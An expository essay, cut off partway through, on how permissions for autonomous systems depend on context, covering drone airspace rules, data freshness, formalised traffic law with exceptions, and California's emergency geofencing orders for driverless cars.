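# Context-dependent permissions for autonomous systems: jurisdiction, data freshness, physical risk and emergencies

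## What it means for a permission to depend on context

A context-dependent permission allows an action in some circumstances and forbids it in others. Autonomous systems, the machines and programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one, work under many such permissions. Suppose a small drone is about to descend to ten metres above the ground. The main European Union rules on drones are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019). In the regulation's "open" category, which covers flights that need no prior authorisation, a drone must stay within 120 metres of the ground, with an allowance for obstacles, so a height of ten metres is not itself a problem. Whether the drone may descend depends on facts outside the action, which make up the action's context.

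A pilot may lower an open-category drone over an empty meadow but not over a festival, because these drones must keep clear of "assemblies of people", gatherings so dense that those present cannot move away. The meadow may also lie in a geographical zone, a portion of airspace where a member state prohibits or restricts drone flights. These zones have a period of validity, so the same descent can be illegal on Friday and legal on Monday. The pilot's permission may also change if a barn next to the meadow catches fire. In the United Kingdom, the Civil Aviation Authority's *UAS.OPEN.060 Responsibilities of the remote pilot* prohibits flying a drone close to or inside an area with an ongoing emergency response unless the responsible services give permission.

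The permission also depends on an engineering condition, which is how recent the drone's camera images are. Suppose the software uses an image to confirm that nobody is below, and requires ten clear metres around the spot. Someone running at five metres per second crosses that margin in two seconds, so an image older than two seconds no longer establishes that the spot is clear. A descent from fifty metres at two metres per second takes twenty-five seconds, so the drone needs a new image at least every two seconds on the way down.

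### Can, may and must

A system's motors, batteries and software determine what it can do, while rules determine what it may and must do. A drone with a charged battery can descend onto a crowd, for example, even if the rules forbid it. Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies permission and obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional scheme, which defines the other terms from obligation. An act is permissible if there is no obligation to refrain from it, impermissible if there is such an obligation, and optional if there is no obligation either way. The scheme resembles the logic of necessity and possibility, except that we cannot infer that an obligatory act will happen or that an act that happens is permissible.

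Descending to ten metres is therefore optional over the empty meadow and impermissible over the crowd. If the drone drifts up to 130 metres above flat ground, the pilot is obliged to bring it down, though 110 metres would be low enough. A control component that only blocks forbidden actions will never start that descent, so the design has to include something else that does.

Standard deontic logic also assumes that obligations cannot conflict, so if an act is obligatory, refraining from it is not. The encyclopedia entry treats that principle as open to dispute, and a drone running out of battery above a fire crew shows why. The drone has to land before it falls, but it also has to stay away from the crew. Its designers need to decide beforehand which duty takes priority.

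### The admissibility test

An action is admissible if the rules allow it in the state of the world at the moment it takes effect. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026), a preprint on controlling autonomous software, expresses this as a function Adm(s, a), which takes a state s and an action a and returns true or false. In its running example, a program tries to write to a file. The write is admissible if the file is unlocked and the storage quota has room left. If another program locks the file a second later, Adm returns false for the same command. Fernandez says a system preserves admissibility if Adm(s, a) is true every time the system acts, in every possible run.

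For the drone a rough version would be that Adm(s, descend) is true if and only if

- the airspace rules in force at this place and time allow the flight;
- now − t ≤ 2 seconds, where t is the time at which the camera took its newest image;
- no assembly of people is below and the drone keeps a safe distance from everyone else;
- no emergency response is under way nearby, or the services in charge have given permission.

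Each line is a condition, one test on the context. The "or" in the last line marks an exception, a rule that overrides a more general rule when its own conditions hold. Exceptions are common enough that a list of conditions joined only by "and" will often be wrong. The European regulation, for instance, lets member states designate zones in which flights are exempt from some of the open category's requirements.

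A fixed list of allowed actions cannot express this test, because it permits a whenever a is on the list, regardless of s. A list that includes the descent lets the drone descend onto the crowd, where the descent is inadmissible, and a list that omits it forbids the descent in the meadow, where it is admissible. Adding more actions to the list does not help, because the problem is with a single entry.

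Listing "descend over an empty meadow" and "descend over a crowd" as separate actions is reasonable, but it only moves the context into their names. Something still has to determine which of the two the drone is about to perform, which is the same admissibility test. Listing every pair of state and action doesn't help much either. Four yes-or-no conditions give only sixteen rows per action, but the age of an image and the distance to the nearest person vary continuously, so a table can handle them only with thresholds, which are rules.

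Computer security had the same difficulty with files. The *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes access control lists, which name the users who may open each file. The owner decides before any request arrives, and the decision stands until somebody revisits it. If nobody does, users accumulate privileges they no longer need. Giving permissions to roles such as "manager" instead of to individuals makes the lists easier to manage, but roles are poorly suited to facts like physical location or recent training. Organisations that try to express such facts through roles end up with many ad hoc roles that have few members each, a problem known as "role explosion".

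Siu, He and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* about agents built on large language models, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The same instruction to delete a file can be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on who gave it and for what task. A filter that either blocks all deletions or allows them all will therefore get one of these cases wrong. Siu and colleagues conclude that security is a relation between an action and its context. They add that it has to be checked at every step because each step changes the context for the next, as happens physically during the drone's twenty-second descent.

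### Four kinds of fact

The four conditions on the drone look alike as lines in a formula, but they rest on different kinds of fact.

Jurisdiction is the authority whose rules apply to an action, usually because of where the action takes effect. It is a legal fact that sensors cannot detect, so a drone has to compare its measured position with a map drawn by someone with authority. The European Commission's regulation sets a minimum age of 16 for most drone pilots and lets member states lower it by up to four years in the open category, but a pilot who relies on the lower age may fly only in that state. A twelve-year-old can therefore fly lawfully on one side of a border but not a few metres away on the other, even with the same drone and the same skill.

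Data age is the time since the newest available reading was taken, not since it arrived. It describes the system's knowledge, so it increases even when the surroundings stay the same. A system can miscalculate it if the timestamps are inaccurate. According to Space.com's *Mars helicopter Ingenuity experiences anomaly on 6th flight, but lands safely*, the helicopter made its sixth flight on Mars at a planned altitude of ten metres. About 54 seconds in, NASA recounts, a glitch lost a single navigation image, and all later images had inaccurate timestamps. The navigation software kept correcting for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung through large oscillations before landing safely. Images kept arriving throughout, but a limit on data age would have been little use if it had relied on their timestamps, because the computed age would have been wrong.

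Physical risk, the chance and severity of bodily harm or damage from an action, has to be estimated because nobody can observe a probability. For flights outside the open category, the European regulation generally requires the operator to assess the risk from factors such as the population density below, the size of the aircraft and whether the pilot can keep it in sight. Two competent assessors can agree on all of these and still disagree about the danger. Rules often avoid this problem by using a condition that is easier to check, as the ban on flying over assemblies of people does. But somebody still has to judge whether the people below could get out of the way, and any fixed line will forbid some safe flights and allow some dangerous ones.

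Emergency status often comes from a declaration by someone entitled to make it, and the declaration itself brings the special rules into force. A system that receives such a message has to establish who sent it, whether the sender had the authority, and whether the declaration still stands, and more sensors will not settle these questions. The British drone rule does not require a declaration. Under the CAA's official guidance, *GM1 UAS.OPEN.060(3)*, an emergency response effort means that police, fire, ambulance or similar services are acting to preserve life, protect the public or respond to a crime in progress, which includes responding to an ordinary road collision. A drone might therefore have to infer the emergency from flashing lights, although lifting the ban still requires permission from the people in charge.

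The conditions also depend on one another. A drone with an exact position fix can still get the jurisdiction wrong if its zone map has expired. The two-second limit on the image is based on an estimate of how fast a person might run into danger.

### Allow, refuse, escalate

Adm has two values, but the checker, the component that applies the policy to a proposed action, may be unable to tell which of them holds. (A policy here is a set of machine-readable rules that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead.) Fernandez accordingly gives the checker three possible answers. It may return "allow" only if the action is admissible, and "refuse" only if it is inadmissible. "Escalate" is for cases in which admissibility is indeterminate. The system then suspends the action, records the request, and waits for a supervisor, who may be a person or another program, to allow or refuse it. The supervisor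 has to judge the state as it stands at that later moment, since that is when the action will take effect. (Fernandez also proves that a correct answer guarantees nothing if the state can change between the check and the act.)

A checker that escalates everything meets all of these requirements, because it never allows or refuses wrongly, but it does no useful work. Anyone assessing a checker therefore needs to know how often it escalates as well as how often it errs.

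Fernandez's conditions also suit ledgers better than aircraft. A bank transfer can wait until Monday, but a drone hovering while it waits for a supervisor drains its battery and eventually has to land, whether or not anyone has replied. Physical systems therefore need a fallback for when the proposed action is inadmissible or the checker cannot establish that it is permitted, and the fallback must be acceptable in the same doubtful circumstances. Where no supervisor can answer in time, a designer may prefer to refuse whenever evidence is missing. The conditions rule that out, because some of the refused actions will have been admissible. Refusing some admissible actions seems reasonable for a drone above a crowd, but much less so where refusing is itself dangerous.

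### Attribute-based access control

The standard security model for rules of this kind is attribute-based access control (ABAC). In a NIST guide, Hu and colleagues define ABAC as a method of granting or denying a subject's request to perform an operation on an object. The system decides by testing the subject's attributes, the object's attributes and the environment conditions against policies written in those terms. The subject may be a person or a "non-person entity" such as an autonomous service. Environment conditions are changing facts that belong to neither subject nor object, and the guide's examples are time, location, threat level and temperature.

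When a request comes in, the access control mechanism collects the relevant attributes and rules, computes a decision and enforces it. The guide's example is a hospital rule that lets every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. A newly hired nurse gets access as soon as the hospital records her post and department, with no change to the rule, and would lose it in the same way if she moved to another department. Access lists and roles are special cases of the model that test a single attribute, "identity" and "role" respectively. A drone rule in this style might let an aircraft under 25 kilograms (subject) descend (operation) in a given block of airspace (object) if no prohibition is in force and no emergency response is under way (environment).

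Of the four conditions, jurisdiction and declared emergencies fit this model most easily, because a rule can represent them as locations and threat levels. Data age fits as a "metaattribute", the guide's term for information about an attribute. Metaattributes can include a score for how fresh a value is, and an access decision may take that score into account. Physical risk fits worst. A rule can test whether the threat level is "high", but a person or system has to work out the level first, and ABAC supplies no method for that. This gap is understandable in a guide that NIST wrote for federal agencies that share information, where the usual harm is that the wrong person sees a record, but it is serious for machines that move.

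The cases that follow are road traffic law, driverless cars at emergency road closures, emergency overrides in aircraft and hospitals, drones, robot arms, insulin pumps, and two problems with software agents: writing policies for a particular task, and approvals that expire before the agent acts. They are useful together because permission depends mainly on a different condition in each, such as the jurisdiction in traffic law or the age of a glucose reading in an insulin pump. They also include written rules, formal models and some evidence of how both perform.

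## Road traffic law as logic: rules that change at a border and give way to exceptions

Road traffic law changes at borders, and most of its rules have exceptions. Legislators wrote it for human drivers and judges, so anyone who wants a self-driving car to obey it must first translate it into rules a computer can check. Most attempts use some form of logic. For example, researchers have turned the statutory duty to keep a safe distance into a formula.

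### A safe distance in metres

Section 4(1) of the German road code, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), generally requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle in front that they can stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. The section gives no number, and neither does the similar rule in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty on which many countries base their national codes. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, by Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, derives a safe distance from the physics of braking and verifies each step with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

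Call the car that has to obey the rule the ego car, as this literature does. It travels at speed v_e and can brake at a rate b_e, while the vehicle in front travels at v_o and can brake at b_o. A vehicle that brakes steadily from speed v at rate b stops after v/b seconds and v²/2b metres. If both vehicles brake as hard as they can from the same moment, the ego car comes to rest behind the other one only if the gap d between them satisfies

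d > v_e²/(2b_e) − v_o²/(2b_o)

Coming to rest behind the other vehicle is not always enough. Suppose a sports car doing 30 m/s (108 km/h), with brakes good for 10 m/s², follows a lorry doing 20 m/s that manages only 5 m/s². The car needs 45 metres to stop and the lorry 40, so the formula gives a safe distance of 5 metres. With a gap of 7 metres, though, the car hits the lorry after about 0.9 seconds, while both are still moving. When the ego car is faster, brakes harder and would stop sooner than the vehicle in front, the gap has to satisfy a different condition:

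d > (v_e − v_o)²/(2(b_e − b_o))

Here that comes to 10 metres. Rizaldi and colleagues combine these conditions into a checker and prove that it returns "true" if and only if the two vehicles never collide.

The proof holds for a model of braking in which the ego car reacts instantly. For two cars at 30 m/s with equal brakes, the safe distance is then zero metres. If the ego car brakes half a second late, which could happen because of an old camera image or slow software, the safe distance grows by 15 metres. So on an ordinary motorway, nearly all of the safe distance can depend on a reaction delay that the proof leaves out.

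### The duty in temporal logic

The formula gives a distance for one instant, while the duty applies for the whole drive and depends partly on what happened a few seconds earlier. Temporal logic handles this with operators such as "always" and "within t seconds". Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote out rules for German motorways in metric temporal logic, whose operators can carry time limits. Their version of section 4(1) needs three operators:

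- G φ means that φ holds now and at every later moment.
- P φ means that φ held at the previous moment.
- O[0,t] φ means that φ held at least once during the last t seconds.

Without exceptions, the duty towards another vehicle would be

G (same lane ∧ in front ⇒ safe distance)

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "if … then". A car would break this rule through no fault of its own whenever somebody swerved into the gap ahead of it. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore add a condition to the "if" part (¬ means "not"):

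G (same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0,t_c] (cut-in ∧ P ¬cut-in) ⇒ safe distance)

The expression in the inner brackets is true only at the moment a cut-in begins, when a cut-in is under way but was not a moment earlier. If t_c is three seconds and another car starts to cut in at second 10, the "if" part is false until second 13, so the ego car complies whatever the gap. After that, the duty applies again. If the inner brackets contained only "cut-in", the three seconds would run from the end of the manoeuvre instead of its start, and a driver who drifted across slowly could suspend the duty for much longer.

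In practice the ego car has to start making room well before second 13, and it may need to brake hard. Section 4(1) also restricts braking hard without good reason. Maierhofer and colleagues formalise that restriction too, and count a gap that is too short as a good reason. Without this exception, a car could breach the section whether or not it braked hard.

Before writing any formulas, the team combined the statute with court decisions and wrote the result in ordinary sentences so that lawyers could check it. They then evaluated the finished rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

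Formulas like these can also filter a car's decisions before it acts. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a large language model proposes a ranked list of driving actions. For each action, the software estimates which states the car could reach while obeying the formalised traffic rules and avoiding the predicted positions of other traffic. If no such state remains at some point in the planning period, the software discards the action and tries the next. When the list runs out, the car follows a fail-safe plan. Lin and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the predictions about other traffic.

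### Crossing a solid line for an ambulance

The cut-in exception is written into the "if" part of the rule, and *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) handles exceptions the same way. This works well for one exception, but each new one makes the "if" part longer, and someone has to rewrite and recheck it. The car also has to rule out every exception before it can establish that the rule applies. For example, under the rule "if the line is solid and there is no siren, do not cross", a car that cannot tell whether it hears a siren cannot establish that the ban applies.

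Defeasible deontic logic keeps the rule and the exception apart. In this version of deontic logic, a rule's conclusion stands unless a stronger rule with an opposing conclusion also applies. The ambulance case takes two rules and a priority:

- r1: solid line ⇒ must not cross
- r2: solid line, siren behind, clear space across the line ⇒ may cross
- r2 > r1

Without a siren, only r1 applies, so the car must not cross. With a siren and clear space, both rules apply, but r2 defeats r1, so the car may cross. If the car cannot establish that there is a siren, r2 does not apply and the ban stands, which seems the right default. Adding another exception requires a new rule and a new priority, but no change to r1. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work that used priorities in this way for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia.

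If somebody forgets the third line, r1 and r2 contradict each other and neither wins. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, use a policy language with similar rules. Without the priority, a policy in that language has two equally valid readings, and the car may cross in only one of them. They regard such ambiguity as a flaw in the policy. Their language also has strict rules, which no other rule can defeat. In their traffic example, the duty to stop for pedestrians who are crossing is strict, so a car under that policy would have to wait for them even with an ambulance behind it.

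### Duties that follow a breach

Suppose there is no siren and the driver crosses anyway. She ought to return to her lane at once, and she may have to pay a fine. She has these duties only because she broke another one, and standard deontic logic cannot express them properly. The duty to return would naturally be written as "it is obligatory that, if you cross, you return". But in classical logic, "if you cross, then X" is true whenever you do not cross. So if not crossing is obligatory, "if you cross, then X" is obligatory for every X, including "if you cross, accelerate", and the duty to return has no more force than a duty to accelerate.

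Some defeasible deontic logics solve this with an ordered chain, in which the symbol ⊗ means roughly "failing that":

r1: solid line ⇒ must not cross ⊗ must return at once ⊗ must pay the fine

Each later duty comes into force only if the one before it was in force and the driver broke it. When she crosses for an ambulance, r2 defeats r1, so there is no breach and no later duty comes into force. Likewise, in the cut-in case, the ego car has not broken the duty to keep its distance, because it had no such duty for t_c seconds.

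An excused crossing of a red light can look the same on camera as an illegal one. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) describes a simulation based on the junction rules of the UK Highway Code, the official guide to driving. Simulated monitors, standing in for cameras or the police, record a "potential violation" whenever a vehicle moves through a red light. They only need to detect the light and the vehicle, because a separate component checks whether the rules allowed that vehicle to go. An ambulance's violation counts as mitigated and carries no penalty, while an ordinary car's is punishable. The paper gives the penalty for failing to comply with a traffic sign as £100 and three points on the licence.

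### Turning right on a red light

In most US states a driver may turn right on a red light after a full stop, unless a sign forbids it. New York State follows this rule, but in New York City drivers may turn on red only where a sign allows it. Germany also forbids the turn by default, but allows it after a full stop where there is a green arrow sign beside the light.

Engineers can model this by writing a separate rule set for each territory and loading the one that matches the car's position. Existing formalisations suit this approach because they draw on particular bodies of law. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff list German traffic law, US state laws and the Vienna Convention as the sources earlier researchers used. Each territory's rule set stays fairly short, and engineers can test or replace it without changing the others.

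The alternative is a single rule set in which the territory is a premise:

- t1: red ⇒ must not turn
- t2: red, full stop, no sign against it, New York State ⇒ may turn
- t3: red, New York City ⇒ must not turn
- t4: red, full stop, sign in favour, New York City ⇒ may turn
- t5: red, full stop, green arrow sign, Germany ⇒ may turn

Here t2, t4 and t5 defeat t1, while t3 defeats t2 and t4 defeats t3. The city lies inside the state, so a car in Manhattan satisfies the territorial premises of both t2 and t3, and the priority of t3 over t2 decides between them. With separate sets for the state and the city, somebody has to copy the state's rules into the city's set, change this one, and keep both copies up to date. In a single set, t1 still applies to a car that cannot determine its location, whereas with separate sets such a car may have no set loaded and need some other fallback.

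The two models can give the same answers for a turn entirely within one territory, but they may differ at a border. Imagine a junction on the northern edge of New York City where the stop line is outside the city and the street the car is turning into is inside it. The car stops, sees no sign, and starts to turn on red, as state law allows. Two seconds later it crosses the boundary, and the software swaps rule sets mid-turn. If the city's set forbids passing a stop line on red, the rule has no effect, because the car has already passed the line. If the set forbids being in a junction after entering on red, the car is now in breach, and a follow-up duty might require it to stop where it is. Rules that depend on earlier events, such as the cut-in clause, raise a further problem, because the software may or may not keep its record of the last few seconds when it swaps rule sets.

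In the single set, each rule can specify the point whose location matters. If the premise of t3 is that the stop line lies in New York City, the city's ban never applies to this turn, and crossing the boundary changes nothing. Logic cannot tell us whether the stop line is the legally correct point, and there may be no court ruling on it. But the author of the rule has to decide in advance, instead of leaving the result to the moment at which the software happens to swap files. (Emergency closures, the subject of the next section, create new boundaries at short notice.)

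A car with separate rule sets could keep the old set until it completes the manoeuvre, though it would then briefly follow one authority's law on another's road. It could instead satisfy both sets throughout. This is easy enough for a right turn, where the car can wait for green, but impossible at the border between Thailand, where traffic keeps left, and Laos, where it keeps right. Separate sets seem adequate for a taxi fleet that never leaves one city. The single set seems better for vehicles that cross borders often, though it needs a larger rule base in which each new territory's rules may interact with the old ones.

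Some researchers let software select the rules. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe an experimental system that retrieves the traffic laws relevant to a scene and uses a language model to interpret them for the car's planner. The system handles regional differences without a hand-written set of rules for each region. However, it has the same difficulty in the middle of a turn, and the retrieval step could miss a rule.

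### Simulated drivers in ordinary and emergency traffic

In the examples so far, the car is told which context it is in. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulated a car that has to infer it. Their model uses active inference, a theory from the life sciences in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to produce the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. The car can stay in its lane or steer across the centre line. It infers the legal context from whether the line is solid or dashed and from a siren, which has an 87.5 per cent chance of sounding in an emergency and a 12.5 per cent chance otherwise. At the start, the car assigns a probability of 12.5 per cent to an emergency. Its preference for reaching the other lane is mild in normal traffic and much stronger in an emergency. It also strongly prefers not to hear other drivers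 honk, which they do if it crosses a solid line.

Constant and colleagues tested seven combinations of line and siren, with ten decisions in each. At a solid line, the car stayed in its lane unless there was an emergency, in which case it crossed despite the honking. It crossed a dashed line with or without an emergency, and when a solid line became dashed in normal traffic, it waited for the dashes. When the emergency began partway through, the car crossed a little later. The model also tracks the car's confidence in its plan. Confidence stayed low while there was no siren, even when the car behaved correctly, and rose once the siren made the context clear. A designer could use low confidence to trigger escalation, though the researchers instead suggest displaying it to other drivers as a coloured light on the roof.

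This is a fairly weak proof of principle. The researchers picked the preferences by hand to illustrate the method, so the behaviour largely follows from the numbers they chose, and they acknowledge that the model has to be built for one specific task. The model also raises a legal difficulty, because the siren makes the other lane attractive enough to outweigh the honking instead of lifting the ban on crossing. A sufficiently strong preference for arriving on time would have the same effect, whereas under r1 and r2 being late does not affect whether crossing is allowed.

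Tummala and Inclezan allow rule-breaking more openly. Their planner steers a car through a small grid of streets and assigns one to three penalty points for violating each prohibition or duty. A controller, rather than the planner, labels the situation as an emergency or not. In an emergency, the planner minimises travel time first and penalties second. Otherwise, it minimises penalties first. On one trip, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and incurred 15 penalty points, because the car entered a "Do not enter" road and broke the speed limit on every stretch. The ordinary plan took 67 units, included a stop for a school bus, and incurred no penalty points.

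If penalties were the only safeguard, a car could still drive at pedestrians when its trip was urgent enough. Tummala and Inclezan therefore give the rules on pedestrians and school buses a very high penalty and exclude any plan that would incur it. They compared their planner with an older one whose "risky" mode looks only for the shortest plan. In one emergency scenario with people crossing the road, the older planner drove on and arrived in two steps, while the new one stopped for them and took three.

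The new planner is slow, however. It needed 3.6 to 5.5 seconds per plan with six possible speeds and 12.6 to 18.6 seconds with eleven, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 seconds for the older one. A car at 30 m/s covers more than 100 metres in 3.6 seconds, so for now the planner is more useful for testing policies than for driving. The scoring is also crude. The emergency plan included driving at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit, although 65 mph would have scored the same because both speeds fall in the highest penalty band and the fastest time band. The researchers chose the scale only as an illustration, but any scale with a top band will have this problem. Other researchers rank the rules by importance instead of giving each violation a penalty score, and a later section compares the two approaches.

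### Translating the rules with a language model

Experts wrote most of these formulas by hand, which is slow for a whole road code. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested whether a language model could do it. They had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. German courts had derived all twenty from a single road marking, the solid white line. For example, drivers may not cross the line to turn left into a driveway, or to identify somebody who has committed a harmless offence, but they may drive over it where it marks the edge of the carriageway.

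The team compared three methods. With nineteen worked examples and each rule in its ordinary wording, the model translated 12 of the 20 rules correctly. With nineteen examples and rules in a simplified, semi-controlled English, it translated 11 correctly. The team's own method used no examples but had four stages, in which the model identified who does what under which conditions, described the scene including anything the rule leaves implicit, mapped this to logic, and wrote the output in a fixed format. With this method, it translated 15 correctly.

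The lead of 15 to 12 is weak evidence that the four stages help. The two methods differed on only five rules, and the staged method did better on four of them, which could easily be luck. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, so we can infer little about newer models from these totals. Still, a rule base with a quarter of its rules wrong is unfit for use in a car, so on these figures the method is a drafting aid for experts.

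All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers even to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into flat prohibitions, and it did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes priority. Some of these errors come from the choice of Prolog as the target language, because it has no built-in temporal operators and needs an extra layer to express priorities between duties. Separately, the model left vague terms undefined. It would produce a condition such as safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle) without specifying what distance is safe.

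### Does "safe gap" resist formalisation?

This last failure may be partly unavoidable. Legal drafters use open-textured terms, words like "reasonable" and "safe" with no fixed boundary, so that a rule can cover situations they did not foresee. Under Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code, for example, drivers at a junction with a stop sign must stop behind the line and then "Wait for a safe gap in the traffic before you move off." *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) includes a precise formula for a car that waits at a junction with a safe gap ahead of it, but leaves the size of the gap for later work. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that people know how to handle phrases such as "take extra care", and that we cannot assume the same of autonomous agents.

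But a vague term seldom makes the whole rule vague. The duty to stop behind the line, which the Highway Code marks as a legal requirement with a capitalised MUST, is easy to formalise. Only the gap is vague, and physics determines much of what counts as safe. A car that has to travel 12 metres to clear the junction, accelerating from rest at 2 m/s², needs about 3.5 seconds. In that time an approaching car at 50 km/h covers 48 metres, so if the gap is any smaller, the other driver has to brake. A margin of two seconds adds another 28 metres. The margin is a matter of judgement, but human drivers make the same judgement at every junction, and "safe distance" was just as vague before Rizaldi and colleagues derived a formula for it. Sometimes the law supplies the number, as in one of the German rules that Zin and colleagues used, which forbids stopping less than three metres from a solid line.

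Maierhofer and colleagues add that traffic rules are imprecise partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, whereas an autonomous car records what happened around it. This seems right, but it doesn't account for ice on the road or a child at the kerb, where a court would expect more than the usual margin. So the objection holds against deriving executable rules from the text alone, but it doesn't show that the rules can't be formalised once somebody with the authority to do so has chosen the numbers.

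The car does not have to choose a single threshold from those numbers. It could treat gaps under 48 metres as unsafe and gaps over 76 metres as safe, and wait or escalate in between. At a stop sign this only causes a delay, because staying behind the line is a safe fallback. It is less helpful for following distance on a motorway, because a car travelling at 30 m/s cannot pause while somebody decides whether it is too close.

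## Driverless cars and declared emergencies in California

Since 1 July 2026, police officers, firefighters and emergency dispatchers in California have been able to order driverless cars out of an area by sending a message to the cars' manufacturers. The boundaries of such an area are set during an emergency, such as a fire or a shooting, and may last only an hour, so engineers can't load them from a map in advance as they could the permanent boundaries in the last section.

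The power comes from section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which the legislature passed in 2024 as Assembly Bill 1777. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted detailed rules in April 2026. In these rules, "manufacturer" includes companies that fit self-driving technology to other firms' cars, such as Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in San Francisco. In December 2025, before the law took effect, a power cut left Waymo's cars stopped in the city's junctions, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

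### What an official can order

Under the statute (FindLaw's January 2025 version), an "emergency geofencing message" directs autonomous vehicles to leave or avoid an area because of an emergency. Any "emergency response official" may send one, including dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. The message must identify a location and give an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. Within two minutes of receiving it, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The section applies only to manufacturers whose vehicles operate without a human operator on board.

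An emergency here means a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. Legislators had considered allowing messages in more situations. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024), which analyzes the bill as it stood that April, lists construction zones and planned events among the grounds for a message. Because a street fair is not sudden or unexpected, an official who wants to keep robotaxis away from one now needs some other power.

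The sender may identify the location by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary method. This is convenient for a dispatcher, but a message that gives only an intersection doesn't show how far the closure extends. Someone at the manufacturer then has to draw the boundary, and two manufacturers could draw different ones around the same fire. Coordinates for the corners of the area would avoid this, though the law doesn't require them.

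### How a closure ends

The natural way to model a closure is as a permission withdrawn for an area by one message and restored by another. The DMV started there. Its 2025 draft, California DMV's *Express Terms*, defined an "avoidance area" as a place where autonomous vehicles may not operate until the agency that sent the message authorises travel again. For a place x and a time t, that gives

closed(x, t) ⇔ an agency has closed an area containing x by time t and has not reopened it since

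The final regulation, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, has no reopening message. The avoidance area lasts for the initial duration that the official gave, or for an extended duration if an official specifies one. The closure therefore has a validity period:

closed(x, t) ⇔ x is in A, and s ≤ t < s + D

where A is the area, s is the time at which the closure starts, and D is the initial duration plus any extension. (The statute doesn't specify whether D runs from the sending of the message or from its receipt, which could matter if a message sits unread.) The same definitions apply to commercial robotaxis through a companion document, also called California DMV's *Order to Adopt*.

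The draft and the final rule have different effects when an official fails to send a message. Suppose an agency closes a street to robotaxis for one hour at 14:00 because of a fire, and the fire is out by 14:20. Under the draft, the agency could reopen the street at once, but if nobody did, it would stay closed to robotaxis indefinitely. Under the final rule, the street reopens at 15:00 even if nobody sends a message. Robotaxis are kept out for 40 minutes after the fire is out because the statute lets officials extend a closure but has no provision for ending one early. If the fire is still burning at 15:00 and the officer in charge is too busy to extend the closure, robotaxis may drive back to the scene.

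The draft's error seems safer for a single fire, but over a year a large city might accumulate many forgotten closures. Under the final rule, manufacturers could reduce the risk by contacting the agency ten minutes before each closure expires. The statute does not prohibit this.

In the last section's terms, a closure is a stronger rule that defeats the ordinary permission to use a street. It only removes permissions, unlike the emergencies in the next section, which add them.

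### Directing a car to leave

In a second change to the definition, the DMV replaced the draft's ban on vehicles operating in the area with a requirement that the manufacturer "issue direction to its fleet". According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), commenters had objected that the draft went further than the statute, and the DMV agreed.

The California DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes a stricter rule than the regulation does. It states that vehicles already inside the zone "must exit", that no more may enter, and that the DMV may restrict or suspend a permit for violations. Suppose a manufacturer takes 90 seconds to direct its fleet to leave, but one car stays for an hour. The manufacturer has met the two-minute limit, but the car has violated the rule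 described in the press release. The regulation should carry more weight than the press release, but the DMV can limit a company's fleet size or area of operation when public safety requires it, and might well do so if the company's cars kept getting stuck.

The two-minute limit is also fairly loose for a moving car. At 30 km/h, a car travels a kilometre in two minutes, so it could drive all the way through a small closure before the manufacturer's deadline.

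Some cars will receive the direction but be unable to follow it, for example because a fire engine is blocking the street or the only way out leads past the fire. The usual fallback makes this worse, because a driverless car that cannot continue its trip is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", which the regulations define as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car that stops in front of a fire station arguably meets this definition, since it is unlikely to hit anything, even though the firefighters need it to move.

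California law relies partly on people to control driverless cars in an emergency. A remote human operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as an official directs. If a car has an override system that lets someone on the spot move it, police and firefighters must have access to that system. According to *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report by the local broadcaster KQED on a hearing the city's supervisors held on 2 March 2026, a deputy fire chief said that remote operators are sometimes unable to move a stalled car. Firefighters then have to move it themselves.

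### Who sent the message?

The statute makes it hard for a manufacturer to verify who sent a closure message. It allows any "commonly available communication methods", which seem to include phone calls, text messages and emails. Callers can fake the number a phone displays, and the list of people entitled to send a message is open-ended.

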